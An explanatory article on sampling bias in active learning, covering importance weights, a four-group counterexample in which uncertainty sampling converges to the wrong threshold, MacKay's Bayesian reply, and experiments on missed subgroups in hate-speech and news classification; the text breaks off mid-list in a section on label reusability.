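# Sampling bias in active learning and its correction by importance weights

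## What is active learning, and in what sense are its labels biased?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning program picks the examples that a person will label. It is closely related to what statisticians call optimal experimental design. Active learning is useful because labels are often expensive, while raw data are usually cheap. For example, a minute of recorded speech costs next to nothing, but *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking its phonemes, the individual sounds, can take nearly seven hours. An active learner spends a small labelling budget on the examples that look most informative.

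An ordinary training set is a random sample of the cases the classifier will later handle, whereas an active learner's training set contains the cases the learner chose to query. The labels are as accurate as any others, since a linguist who hears an odd recording still writes down what is in it. However, the choice of recordings is skewed. Sampling bias is this mismatch between the queried points and the population, caused by the learner's choices. Dasgupta's survey of the theory, *Two faces of active learning*, ranks it as the most fundamental challenge in the field.

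### Learning from a random sample

Ordinary supervised learning starts from a population: a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is a point, such as the description of a molecule, and y is its label, say + if the molecule binds to a certain target and − if it does not. The learner must pick one classifier h from a fixed set of candidates, the hypothesis class H. All straight-line boundaries would be one such class. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on each prediction; the simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The learner's goal is a small expected loss,

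L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

which is the average loss over the whole population. Under zero-one loss it is just the error rate. The best classifier in the class, written h\*, is the member of H with the smallest expected loss. It may still make plenty of mistakes, as the best straight line does when the true border is a curve. If some classifier in H labels all the data without error, the data are separable.

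Nobody can compute L(h) directly, because P is unknown. The learner instead takes n labelled examples and averages the loss over them:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many fresh samples, the estimates would average out to L(h). Each example comes from P, so its expected loss is L(h), and the mean of n such losses also has expectation L(h). As n grows, the estimates scatter less around L(h), so a classifier that does well on a large sample should also do well on the population.

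Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, state two conditions for this reasoning: the examples must be independent draws from the population, and they must not have been used to choose h. Training always breaks the second condition, so a classifier tends to do better on the sample it was fitted to than on fresh data. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect overfitting bias, and reserve the term statistical bias for the bias that comes from choosing the points, which is present even for a classifier fixed in advance.

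### What changes when the learner picks the points

Suppose 90% of a population consists of typical points and 10% of odd ones. Classifier A mislabels 2% of the typical points and 30% of the odd ones, so its true error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. An active learner that favors odd points might query the two kinds equally often. A's average error on the queried points then approaches 16% as the sample grows, so collecting more labels in the same way does not correct the estimate.

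Let q(x) be the rate at which the learner queries points like x, and P(x) their share of the population. The average loss over queried points has the expectation E[(q(x)/P(x)) · ℓ], taken over the population. Because q/P averages to 1, the gap between this expectation and L(h) equals the covariance of q/P with the loss. The estimate is therefore too high if the learner over-samples the points on which h does badly, and too low if it under-samples them. Farquhar and colleagues measured the estimate and found it too high, because active learning selects the hardest points. The usual correction is to multiply each queried point's loss by an importance weight, equal to one over the probability of querying that point.

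The skew also remains in the data after the learner that caused it is replaced. Settles points out that a training set built this way is tied to the model that chose the queries, so a team that later switches to another kind of model may find the old labels less useful.

### The query loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the most common form of active learning its name, uncertainty sampling. They wanted to sort news stories by topic, and many topics are rare. If one story in 1,000 belongs to a topic and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no story on the topic at all (the chance is about 61%), and a classifier cannot learn a category from negative examples alone. Their loop, in the general form that Dasgupta gives it, runs as follows:

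1. Label a few random points.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
3. Query the unlabelled point about which the classifier is least certain.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For a task with two labels, the "least certain" example is usually the one whose estimated probability of + is nearest to 0.5. With a straight-line boundary, that is the point closest to the line. Lewis and Gale departed from the scheme by starting from three known members of the topic instead of random stories and by requesting four labels per round. On news headlines, the loop cut the number of labels needed for a given quality by up to 500-fold. Lewis and Gale also noted that, in theory, a single classifier underestimates its own uncertainty and an unrepresentative one biases the choice of examples.

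Settles illustrates the appeal of active learning with a toy data set of 400 points from two overlapping clouds. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, reached 70% accuracy when fitted to 30 random points and 90% when fitted to 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling. Most of the random points lay far from the border between the clouds and so carried little information about where it ran. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where 30 labels gave 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

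In Dasgupta's loop, the learner holds a fixed pool of unlabelled points and can rank all of them before each query. In the stream setting, points arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to ask for a label. Settles finds the pool setting more common in applications and the stream setting better suited to devices with little memory. In both settings, the learner can query only real data. Earlier researchers had also let the learner invent its own queries, and in one handwriting project the human labellers received images with no recognisable character.

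A stream learner can toss a weighted coin for each arriving point, so every point has a known query probability. The pool loop above always takes the top-ranked point, so every other point has a query probability of zero in that round, and its weight, one over that probability, is undefined. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require every unlabelled point to have some chance of selection. A pool learner can meet this requirement by occasionally picking a point at random.

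### Twenty labels in place of a million

The classic argument for accepting the bias uses a simple problem in which the learner's gain is easy to count. The points lie on a line, and each classifier in the hypothesis class has a threshold w, labeling points at or above w as + and points below it as −. Dasgupta notes that if the data are separable, meaning that some threshold makes no mistakes, a learner given random examples needs about 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, or about a million labels for an error of one in a million.

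An active learner draws the same million points without labels. When the points are sorted along the line, their hidden labels must form a run of minuses followed by a run of pluses, so the learner only has to find where they switch. It first asks for the label of the median point. If the label is +, the switch lies to the left, and the learner next asks about the point at the 25th percentile. If it is −, the learner asks about the 75th. Each answer halves the range that can contain the switch. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 labels are enough to infer all the others.

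The version space is the set of classifiers that are still possible given the labels seen so far, in this case a set of thresholds. Each query in a binary search halves it. Most of the theory of active learning tries to extend this method to richer hypothesis classes and noisier data. Active learning does not always save labels in these settings. Settles reports that with linear classifiers, it needs as many labels as random sampling in the worst case.

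### A biased estimate and a wrong classifier

The 20 queried points are a very unrepresentative sample of the line. A candidate threshold slightly too far to the right might mislabel 1% of the population. After seven answers, the search has narrowed to less than 1% of the points, and the remaining 13 queries all fall within that stretch. If about half of them land to the right of the true switch, the candidate gets six or seven of the 20 queried points wrong, so its estimated error is about a third, although its true error is 1%. The learner still finds the right threshold, because on separable data a single mistake rules out a classifier, no matter how the learner chose the point.

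When a learner picks its own points and applies no correction, the average loss over the queried points is almost always a biased estimate of L(h). People often confuse this with the question of whether the learner ends with the wrong classifier, which depends on whether the bias changes the ranking of the candidates. Suppose classifier A from the earlier example has two rivals, and the learner again queries typical and odd points equally often.

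| Classifier | Error on typical points | Error on odd points | True error | Error on queried points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| C | 3% | 40% | 6.7% | 21.5% |

All three estimates are too high. This doesn't affect the choice between A and C, since A has the lower error on either measure. But it reverses the order of A and B, so a learner that relies on its queried points will choose B. A bias that moved every estimate by the same amount would not change which classifier the learner chooses. Dasgupta describes a learner that uses this fact. It guesses some labels without querying them, and a wrong guess shifts the estimated error of every classifier still in contention equally, so their ranking stays the same.

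A learner is consistent if it converges to the best classifier in the class as the number of labels grows without limit. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford treat consistency as a baseline guarantee and observe that several early active learners lack it when the data are not separable. Dasgupta gives a small data set of four groups of points on a line, on which the query loop settles permanently on a classifier with twice the error of the best one.

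*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one version of uncertainty sampling, with its own rule for drawing points, converges to the optimal predictor for linear models. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) suggests why results vary so much. Most classifiers are trained to minimize a smooth substitute for the error rate, whereas uncertainty sampling approximately descends a smoothed version of the error rate itself, so it can beat a classifier trained on all the data. But the descent can stop at any stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, and different starting samples can lead to different final classifiers, some of them much worse than random sampling would give.

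Farquhar and colleagues recount that MacKay (1992) dismissed the bias on Bayesian grounds. A Bayesian learner updates its beliefs about the model's parameters in proportion to the probability of the observed labels under each setting. The rule that picked the points depends only on data already seen, so it contributes the same factor for every setting and cancels. This argument holds if some setting of the parameters describes the population correctly. If none does, the learner can only look for the best available approximation, and which one is best depends on where the points are. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that a skewed sample did not impair predictions for unseen data when the model class was correct, but made predictions much worse across the target distribution, on which the learner is meant to do well,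 when the model class was incorrect.

Correcting the bias in the loss estimate does not always improve the trained model. When Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias, linear regression improved, and its test loss came close to the best achievable after few labels. But neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits became slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting bias, which makes a flexible model look better than it is, whereas over-sampling hard points makes it look worse. For those networks the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled, so removing the sampling bias left nothing to offset the overfitting bias.

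## How can an active learner settle on the wrong classifier, even with unlimited labels?

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show how this can happen in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, using a data set of points on a line that Dasgupta reuses in his survey. The points fall into four groups, and the hypothesis class is again the set of thresholds. The table gives each group's share of the population and the labels that yield the published error figures. The positions are illustrative and make each step easy to check by hand.

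| Group | Share of population | Position on the line | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0 to 10 | all − |
| 2 | 5% | 12 to 14 | all + |
| 3 | 5% | 35 to 65 | − below 50, + from 50 up |
| 4 | 45% | 90 to 100 | all + |

From left to right, the labels change from − to +, back to −, then to + again. A threshold classifier changes its label only once, so every threshold makes some mistakes. The best classifier in the class is a threshold at 11, which mislabels only the lower half of group 3, or 2.5% of the population. A threshold at 50 mislabels all of group 2, or 5%. A threshold between 14 and 35 makes both mistakes, so its error is 7.5%.

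The error therefore has two local minima, at 11 and 50, so a small move in either direction from 50 increases it.

### Tracing the queries

Suppose the learner starts with ten random labels, five from group 1 and five from group 4. It fits the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on its labels, and places it midway between the labelled points on either side. If the highest − is at 9 and the lowest + is at 93, the threshold starts at 51. The learner then queries the nearest unlabelled point, refits, and repeats. With a dense pool, the first six queries go like this:

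| Query | Threshold before the query | Point queried | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 | + |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | − |
| 3 | 43 | 43 | − |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | − |
| 5 | 49 | 49 | − |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | + |

Before the second query, the threshold is at 30, in the empty stretch between groups 2 and 3. The closest point of group 3 is 5 units away and the closest point of group 2 is 16 units away, so the learner queries group 3. From then on, it has a − label and a + label inside group 3. The midpoint between them is also inside group 3, and so is every later query. The threshold converges to 50, where the error is 5%.

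The same thing happens with any ten starting points from groups 1 and 4, because the midpoint between a point in 0–10 and a point in 90–100 always lies between 45 and 55, which is inside group 3. Whichever label the first query returns, the second query also falls in group 3, and so does every later one.

Group 2 lies far below a point known to be −, so the fitted threshold classifier predicts − for all its points with high confidence. These predictions are all wrong, but the learner only queries points where the classifier's confidence is low, so it never collects a label from group 2 that would correct them.

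### How likely is the bad start?

Groups 1 and 4 hold 90% of the population, so the probability that n random starting labels all come from those two groups is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% for 10 labels, 12% for 20 and about 0.5% for 50.

In this layout the true risk is higher, because a starting label from group 3 does not help. A − label from group 3 pushes the threshold further from group 2, and a + label leads the learner to query the rest of group 3. The outcome depends on whether the starting sample includes a point from group 2. The chance that it includes none is 0.95ⁿ for n starting labels, which is 60% for 10 labels and 36% for 20.

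The failure also depends on where the groups lie. If group 2 covered 20 to 30 instead of 12 to 14, the + from the first query would move the threshold to 30, at the edge of group 2. The learner would query a point there, get a + and go on to find the best threshold. A first answer of − would still have left it stuck on the wrong threshold. The example proves that the loop can fail permanently, but it doesn't show how often real data have a group where the learner never queries. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimension, since there are more places where the learner could miss such a group.

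The learner can stay at the wrong threshold indefinitely only if its supply of unlabelled points is also unlimited. In a fixed pool of 10,000, it runs out of points in group 3 after about 500 queries, and the nearest unlabelled point to the threshold is then in group 2. The learner starts to collect + labels that contradict its threshold, but it already has about 250 − labels from the lower half of group 3, which count against the threshold at 11. It moves only when the labels from group 2 outnumber those − labels, after roughly 760 labels in all. A random sample of that size would have ranked the two thresholds correctly about 99% of the time. In a pool of a million points, the learner needs about 75,000 labels before it moves, so a bigger pool delays the correction, even though it ought to help an active learner.

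### Missed groups and wrong proportions

This example involves two separate faults that need different remedies. The first is a missed group, as the learner never queries group 2 and so uses no labels from it. The second is wrong proportions, where the learner has labels from every region that matters, but in numbers that don't match the population.

In the escape from the fixed pool, the labels were already in the wrong proportions, so the learner kept preferring the wrong threshold while it collected labels from group 2. The same problem can appear much earlier. Suppose a learner starts with 20 random labels, one of them from group 2 and one from the lower half of group 3. The thresholds at 11 and 50 each make one mistake on this sample. If the learner breaks the tie in favor of 50, its next 30 queries land in group 3, and about half of them are labeled −. The threshold at 11 now gets 16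 of the 50 labels wrong, an estimated error of 32%, while the threshold at 50 gets one wrong, an estimated error of 2%. Their true errors are 2.5% for the threshold at 11 and 5% for the threshold at 50. If the learner had broken the tie in favor of 11, it would have kept the best threshold.

The two thresholds disagree only about group 2 and the lower half of group 3, so the learner prefers 11 if it has more labels from group 2 than from the lower half of group 3. Points from group 2 are twice as common in the population, but the learner's sample contains only one of them and 16 from the lower half of group 3. Each new query near 50 widens the gap.

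Importance weights can correct wrong proportions, because a rare label from group 2 can count for many, but they cannot correct for a missed group, which has no labels to weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the query rule gives some points in the pool no chance of selection, even their corrected estimate falls short of the true loss, on average, by the total loss on those points divided by the size of the pool. Suppose a learner never queries group 2 and weights everything else correctly. It estimates an error of 0% for the threshold at 50, whose mistakes are all in group 2, and the true 2.5% for the threshold at 11, so it still picks the wrong one.

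Li's master's thesis, *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency* (2020), describes an extreme case of wrong proportions. To run uncertainty sampling without limit on a small simulated pool, Li let the learner, a logistic regression, query the same point repeatedly. The learner ended up alternating between the two points closest to the boundary, because labelling either one moved the boundary towards the other. Each repeat returned a label the learner already had, and the training set came to consist mostly of copies of those two points.

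Li's results were worse than those of ordinary active learning on the smooth loss that logistic regression minimizes, but sampling may not be the only cause. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty that discourages extreme fits. In the software Li used, the loss is a sum over the training points, so the penalty has less influence as copies accumulate. Li attributes part of the inconsistency to this weakening penalty, which lets the classifier become very confident based on two points.

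### Why separable data hide the problem

On separable data, the best classifier has zero error in every region, so its average error stays zero however heavily any region is over-sampled. Sampling proportions alone therefore cannot make a learner that minimizes average loss on its queried points prefer a worse classifier. This is why the binary search in the previous section worked despite its extremely lopsided sample.

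When no classifier in the class fits the data perfectly, the best one accepts mistakes on some points to avoid mistakes on others, and the right trade-off depends on how common each kind of point is. The threshold at 11 is best only because the lower half of group 3 is rarer than group 2. If the lower half of group 3 made up 6% of the population, the threshold at 50 would be best. A learner that changes these proportions is therefore looking for the best classifier for a different population.

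The proportions in which a learner samples different regions can affect which classifier it settles on when different classifiers in the class are best in different regions. Noisy labels alone do not have this effect. Suppose the true rule is a threshold at 50 and a labeller flips one label in ten everywhere on the line. The data are no longer separable, since every threshold makes mistakes, but the threshold at 50 is still the best guess at every point. No choice of proportions can therefore favor another threshold in the long run.

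A richer hypothesis class can remove that conflict, but the learner can still miss the same group. If the learner can use any classifier with up to three switches between − and +, the four groups become separable and the best classifier has no error. But a single switch perfectly fits the ten starting labels from groups 1 and 4, as well as every label the learner later collects in group 3. A learner that prefers the simplest fit therefore stops at the same threshold as before, with a 5% error. Separability ensures that the best classifier fits every label the learner sees, but the learner may still never sample the group that would rule out a worse one.

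The reverse mistake is to treat data as separable when they are not. Dasgupta describes a stream learner by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that keeps the whole version space, queries a point only if the surviving classifiers disagree about it, and discards every classifier that gets a queried label wrong. This works for separable data, but on the four groups the result depends on the order in which points arrive. If a point from group 2 arrives before any from the lower half of group 3, its + label eliminates every threshold above it, the survivors agree about group 3, and the learner ends at 11. If a point from the lower half of group 3 arrives first, its − label eliminates the threshold at 11. The survivors then agree, wrongly, that group 2 is negative, so the learner never queries it and ends at 50. Points from group 2 are twice as common as points from the lower half of group 3, so the learner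 ends at the wrong threshold one time in three. It cannot recover, because it discarded the best classifier for a single error, and even the best classifier makes some errors on these data.

### MacKay's reply

The Bayesian argument of MacKay for ignoring the bias, that the query rule cancels out of the learner's update, has a short derivation. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, here the position of the threshold. At each step t the query rule picks a point xₜ with some probability π(xₜ | earlier data), and the label yₜ arrives with probability p(yₜ | xₜ, θ). The learner's updated belief about θ is

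p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Π π(xₜ | earlier data) × Π p(yₜ | xₜ, θ).

The middle product contains no θ, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This is an example of the likelihood principle, which holds that data affect inference about θ only through their probability under each value of θ. The cancellation requires a query rule that uses only the points and labels already in hand. If the rule used hidden labels, the choice of point would itself be informative about θ.

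The derivation is correct, but a learner that follows it can still settle on the wrong threshold. Suppose a Bayesian learner assumes that labels match a threshold 90% of the time and are flipped the other 10%. Where the thresholds at 11 and 50 disagree, each label multiplies the odds by nine in favor of the threshold that predicted it. A random sample of 1,000 labels contains about 50 from group 2, all favoring 11, and about 25 from the lower half of group 3, all favoring 50, so the net odds are 9²⁵ to 1 for the threshold at 11. If the learner instead uses 100 queries from the loop, all in group 3 and about half of them below 50, the odds are 9⁵⁰ to 1 for the threshold at 50. Both updates are valid under the same model, and each makes the learner nearly certain of a different threshold.

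The two samples conflict because the model wrongly assumes that exceptions to the threshold are scattered evenly along the line. The exceptions actually fill one whole region and are absent elsewhere. If the labels had followed a threshold at 50 with random flips, labels from group 2 and from the lower half of group 3 would both have favored 50 nine times out of ten, and the two samples would have agreed.

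Taking the logarithm of the last product in the formula gives an equally weighted sum of losses over the queried points. With many labels, the starting beliefs p(θ) have little effect, so the Bayesian learner picks the classifier that minimizes the uncorrected average loss over those points.

In the abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay states that all of his criteria for choosing data assume a correct hypothesis space, and concedes that this "may prove to be their main weakness". A Bayesian could respond by using a better model. A model that allowed three switches could represent the four groups, and a learner that averaged over all the classifiers that fit its labels would remain unsure about group 2 and so have a reason to query it. This is a reasonable response when someone can write down such a model. The threshold example concerns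 the other cases, where the learner must find the best classifier in a class that is too simple.

### Who noticed it first

MacKay is the earlier of the two sources that Farquhar and colleagues credit with noting the bias, but he raised it mainly to explain why it should do no harm. Lewis and Gale warned about unrepresentative classifiers in 1994. Neither had much effect on how people designed query rules. Most work of that period assumed that the learner had little systematic error and chose data to reduce the random scatter in its predictions. Early theory mostly dealt with separable data, where wrong proportions cannot do harm.

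By 2006 Schütze and colleagues had discussed missed groups in text classification, a practical setting that Dasgupta and Hsu cite alongside their own example. In 2008 Dasgupta and Hsu added an example that anyone could verify and made a stronger criticism. Earlier doubts about active learning had mostly been that it might waste labels. The four-group example showed that a common family of query rules is not consistent, so a learner using one of them can remain worse than random sampling by some margin, however many labels it gets. Dasgupta and Hsu used the example to motivate their own method, which samples at random within clusters.

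The example then became standard. In *A tutorial on active learning*, Dasgupta and Langford presented it right after the usual query loop, with the comment "Not consistent!", and required consistency of every method they taught afterward.

Practice changed less than theory. In 2020 Li still described inconsistency as a fundamental problem that receives little attention, and thought its exact link to sampling bias was unclear. In 2021 Farquhar and colleagues reported that almost all active learning research still used the unweighted average over queried points.

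## Does this failure happen with real data?

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested whether active learning misses groups in real text by leaving known groups out of the starting labels. Such tests are rare because someone has to know that a group exists to notice that a classifier overlooks it. Silcock and Löwe used collections in which people had already marked the groups. They hid these marks from the learner and used them only to build the starting sets and score the final classifiers.

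Silcock and Löwe chose a setting in which active learning should be especially useful. A researcher wants a classifier for a rare kind of document, about 1% of a collection, so labeling 1,000 random documents would turn up only about ten examples. The researcher therefore finds the first examples some other way, usually with a keyword search, which favors some kinds of example over others. Their example is news about contraception, where "the pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and "birth control" looks precise but returns coverage heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives.

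### Hate speech and news topics

The first collection, Measuring Hate Speech, holds 39,565 social media comments, each rated by several annotators. The classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training comments. The starting set had 50 such comments and 50 others. In the biased version, all 50 hateful comments attacked Muslims, the largest subgroup, so the learner had to find hate speech against the other seven subgroups (such as Jews, Christians and Hindus) through its own queries. Ten rounds of 100 queries brought the total to 1,100 labels. After each round, Silcock and Löwe retrained DistilRoBERTa, a compact pretrained language model, on all the comments labeled so far.

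The second collection, AG News, consists of news articles sorted by topic. The rare class combined World and Sports articles and was reduced to 1% of the collection. The starting set contained World articles but no Sports articles.

Silcock and Löwe compared eight query strategies with random sampling and repeated every experiment 25 times. The table gives the average results from the biased starting sets. Recall (R) is the share of the rare class that the classifier finds, and precision (P) is the share of the documents it flags that belong to the class. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

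| Strategy | What it queries | Hate speech: recall on missing subgroups | Hate speech: recall on starting subgroup | Hate speech: F1 | AG News: recall on missing subgroup | AG News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | a random draw | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | documents with a predicted probability nearest 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | documents on which randomly thinned versions of the classifier disagree | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
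| Core-Set | documents far from every labelled one | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | a varied set of uncertain documents | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| CAL | documents that get different predictions from similar labelled ones | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Discriminative active learning (DAL) | documents least like the labelled set | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 1 | half from predicted members of the class, half from the rest | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
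| Class-balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL on a pool with equal numbers of predicted members and others | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

Least confidence, Lewis and Gale's uncertainty sampling, found about one of the 63 test comments that attack the missing subgroups. Random sampling found about 11, and DAL found about 35. On AG News, all eight strategies found most of the Sports articles, and least confidence had the highest F1.

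### Why the two collections differ

Silcock and Löwe attribute the hate speech result to the missed-group mechanism, because a classifier trained on hate speech against Muslims confidently labels hate speech against other religions as harmless. They suggest that the failure did not occur on AG News because the classifier separated the rare class well and needed only a few labelled Sports articles to learn the whole subgroup. On hate speech, average precision stayed at or below 0.12 in every round, so the classifier remained poor at recognising the class. Silcock and Löwe offer this as a possible explanation, since they have only two collections to compare.

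Their counts of queried comments suggest that the failure also had another cause. Least confidence queried 69 hateful comments on average, 39% of them from the missing subgroups, although those subgroups made up 64% of the hateful comments left in the pool. The explanation predicts this skew. But 39% of 69 is about 27 comments, and random sampling would be expected to find about eight. Least confidence therefore had about three times as many labels from the missing subgroups as random sampling, yet recalled far fewer of their comments.

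Least confidence also recalled only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, for which it had about 90 labels. When the starting set covered all the religions, it still found only 5% of the hateful comments, against 35% for random sampling. So much of its failure on this task doesn't depend on the biased start. One possible cause is that it oversampled harmless comments that the classifier found hard to tell from hate speech. These made up most of its queries, and a classifier fitted to so many of them may flag very little. Silcock and Löwe did not test this.

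DAL trains a second model to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then queries the documents that this model is most sure are unlabelled. On hate speech, it found 101 hateful comments in 1,000 queries, 94 of them from the missing subgroups. DAL does not use the classifier's predicted probabilities, but ignoring them is not enough to find the missing subgroups, because Core-Set also ignores them and recalled no more of those subgroups than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe's experiments do not explain why DAL and Core-Set differ.

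DAL was less useful on AG News, where it queried only 83 articles from the rare class, compared with 219 for least confidence, and ended with a lower F1. Version 2 of class-balanced DAL found 335 by drawing from a pool in which the classifier predicted half the articles to be in the class. These predictions were right 50–60% of the time on AG News but only about 10% on hate speech, where the balancing lowered recall on the missing subgroups.

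### How F1 hides a missed group

F1 differed little between the strategies on hate speech. Version 2 of class-balanced DAL scored 0.14 and DAL scored 0.16, even though one found 12% of the missing subgroups and the other found 55%. The F1 of random sampling was not significantly worse than the best in the table.

This happens partly because low precision keeps the score low. If precision is 10%, raising recall from 20% to 55% lifts F1 only from 0.13 to 0.17. F1 also counts each document equally, so a small subgroup has little effect on it. In practice, nobody has subgroup labels, so a researcher who compares strategies by F1 alone could easily choose one that misses most of a subgroup.

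DAL did not produce a good hate speech classifier. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms.

Silcock and Löwe state several limits. The biased start mattered in only one of their two collections, so they can't say which properties of a task make the bias persist. Their starting sets came entirely from one subgroup, and a keyword search would probably give a less extreme set. The subgroups were small: one had a single test comment, and the number of Sports articles in the AG News test set varied between 13 and 24. The experiments used one classifier, one labelling budget and only English text. Silcock and Löwe used the test sets to choose the number of training passes, but they tuned it only for random sampling, which should not favor the active strategies.

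### Earlier reports of missed groups

Researchers reported missed groups in text long before pretrained language models. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, studied how to decide when a classifier is good enough to use. They argued that the bias in actively chosen training sets makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a class at all, and gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this difficulty. In the Reuters news collection, they found that about a third of the relevant documents were in groups the learner still missed after 100 rounds.

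The next year, the same three researchers tried a remedy in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). They ran uncertainty sampling on 43 Reuters categories, starting from five relevant and five irrelevant documents. The resulting classifiers were typically right about most documents they flagged but missed many relevant ones. In category E51, precision was 84% and recall 23%. In GVIO, recall reached 54% after 200 rounds, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labelled documents.

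To fix this, they found ten terms that were unusually common among the labelled documents and, after the first 50 rounds, queried only documents containing at least one of them. In GVIO, matching documents were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as documents in the whole pool, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of the relevant ones. Querying them raised recall to about 69%. Across all 43 categories, recall rose by an average of only 5.1% relative to its original value. Medium-sized categories gained the most, the smallest did not change, and the three largest got slightly worse.

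These experiments show that the groups existed and that the learner passed over them. Velipasaoglu and colleagues did not include random sampling in their comparison, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it would have done better.

*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) tested uncertainty sampling on finding names in text, with one common type of name and one rarer type. The learner started from sets of 20 sentences and queried either single words or whole sentences. Some of the starting sets contained no names of the rarer type.

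To provoke the failure, they built a collection in which the rarer type of name made up about a tenth of all names and never shared a sentence with the common type. Starting from sentences without any names, the learner ignored the rarer type for over 4,000 words when it queried single words, and for almost 30,000 when it queried sentences. It eventually found the rarer type by accident, when it mistook a few rare names for common ones with low confidence and so queried them. When it queried sentences, the learner did worse than random sampling with every type of starting set except the one rich in rare names.

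On two collections without this artificial separation, the problem was milder. Between a quarter and a third of the sentences with a common name also contained a rare one, so a learner that queried whole sentences picked up rare names while looking for common ones. On biomedical text, the missed type was almost no longer a problem for this learner, but the learner still did no better than random sampling from most starting sets. On newswire text, it did much better than random sampling from every starting set. A learner that queried single words still neglected the rarer names when the starting set lacked them.

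Silcock and Löwe also cite Attenberg and Provost (2011), who saw learners overlook groups within a rare class and warned that aggregate scores hide this failure. Until 2026, it was unclear whether fine-tuned language models would fail in the same way, since pretraining might already have separated the overlooked groups from the rest. On hate speech, at least, pretraining did not prevent the failure.

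### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

Settles warned that labels chosen for one model may be less useful to another. This matters because teams often change models after collecting labels, or use a small model to choose queries when the final one is too slow to retrain every round. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) found in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that training a new model on actively chosen data did not consistently beat training it on a random sample. The benefits of active learning also varied between models and tasks, and a team with one labelling budget cannot try several strategies first to see which works.

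Using a similar model to choose the examples does not solve this problem. Experiments in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) showed that BERT and ELECTRA, two language models of similar size and power, could not stand in for each other when choosing which examples to label for named entity recognition. On AG News, the mismatch between the model that chose the examples and the final model still hurt performance with a more modern measure of uncertainty.

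van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call the model that chooses the labels the selector and the model trained on them the consumer. They count a labelled set as reusable if the consumer does at least as well with it as with a random sample of the same size. Earlier work on this question had been inconclusive. In the largest study, Tomanek and Morik (2011) found no pair of classifiers that always worked well together, and no support for the idea that similar classifiers make good pairs. That work had looked only at uncertainty sampling.

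Importance-weighted active learning, which queries points at random and weights each by one over its query probability, looked more promising. Its developers claimed that its labelled sets would be reusable because the weighted loss estimates are unbiased. Van Tulder and Loog argue that this is not enough, because the weights make the sample match the population on average but cannot add labels in regions where the selector asked for few. A consumer model that depends on those regions has less information than it would get from a random sample.

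In one example, four groups of points lie on a line, labelled +, −, +, − from left to right. The two outer groups each hold 1% of the data. The model that chooses which points to label is linear, so it can draw only one boundary. Its best boundary lies between the two large groups and misclassifies the small ones, so it mostly queries points near the middle. The model trained on those labels is a support vector machine with a flexible boundary. It could label all four groups correctly, but it gets few labels from the outer two. With small samples, it did worse than the same machine trained on randomly chosen points.

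van Tulder and Loog also asked what would guarantee reusability on every possible problem. They derived two necessary conditions:

- Every classifier available to the consumer must also be available to the selector. Otherwise the consumer may need to judge candidates that the selector never had to consider.
- The selector's best classifier must be available to the consumer. Otherwise the selector stops collecting evidence once it can rule out the consumer's candidates, and the consumer may be unable to tell which of them is best.

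Together, these conditions require the selector to be at least as flexible as the consumer but to gain nothing from any extra flexibility. Even meeting them does not guarantee reusability when labels are limited. In practice, the selector and consumer have to be almost the same model. The conditions concern guarantees, so a pair of models that doesn't meet them may still do well on a particular data set.

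The experiments on existing data gave mixed results. van Tulder and Loog used a linear selector, six kinds of consumer and four data sets, and averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data:

- On a handwriting recognition data set, importance-weighted selection gave one support vector machine better results than random sampling and left another about equal. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling for both.
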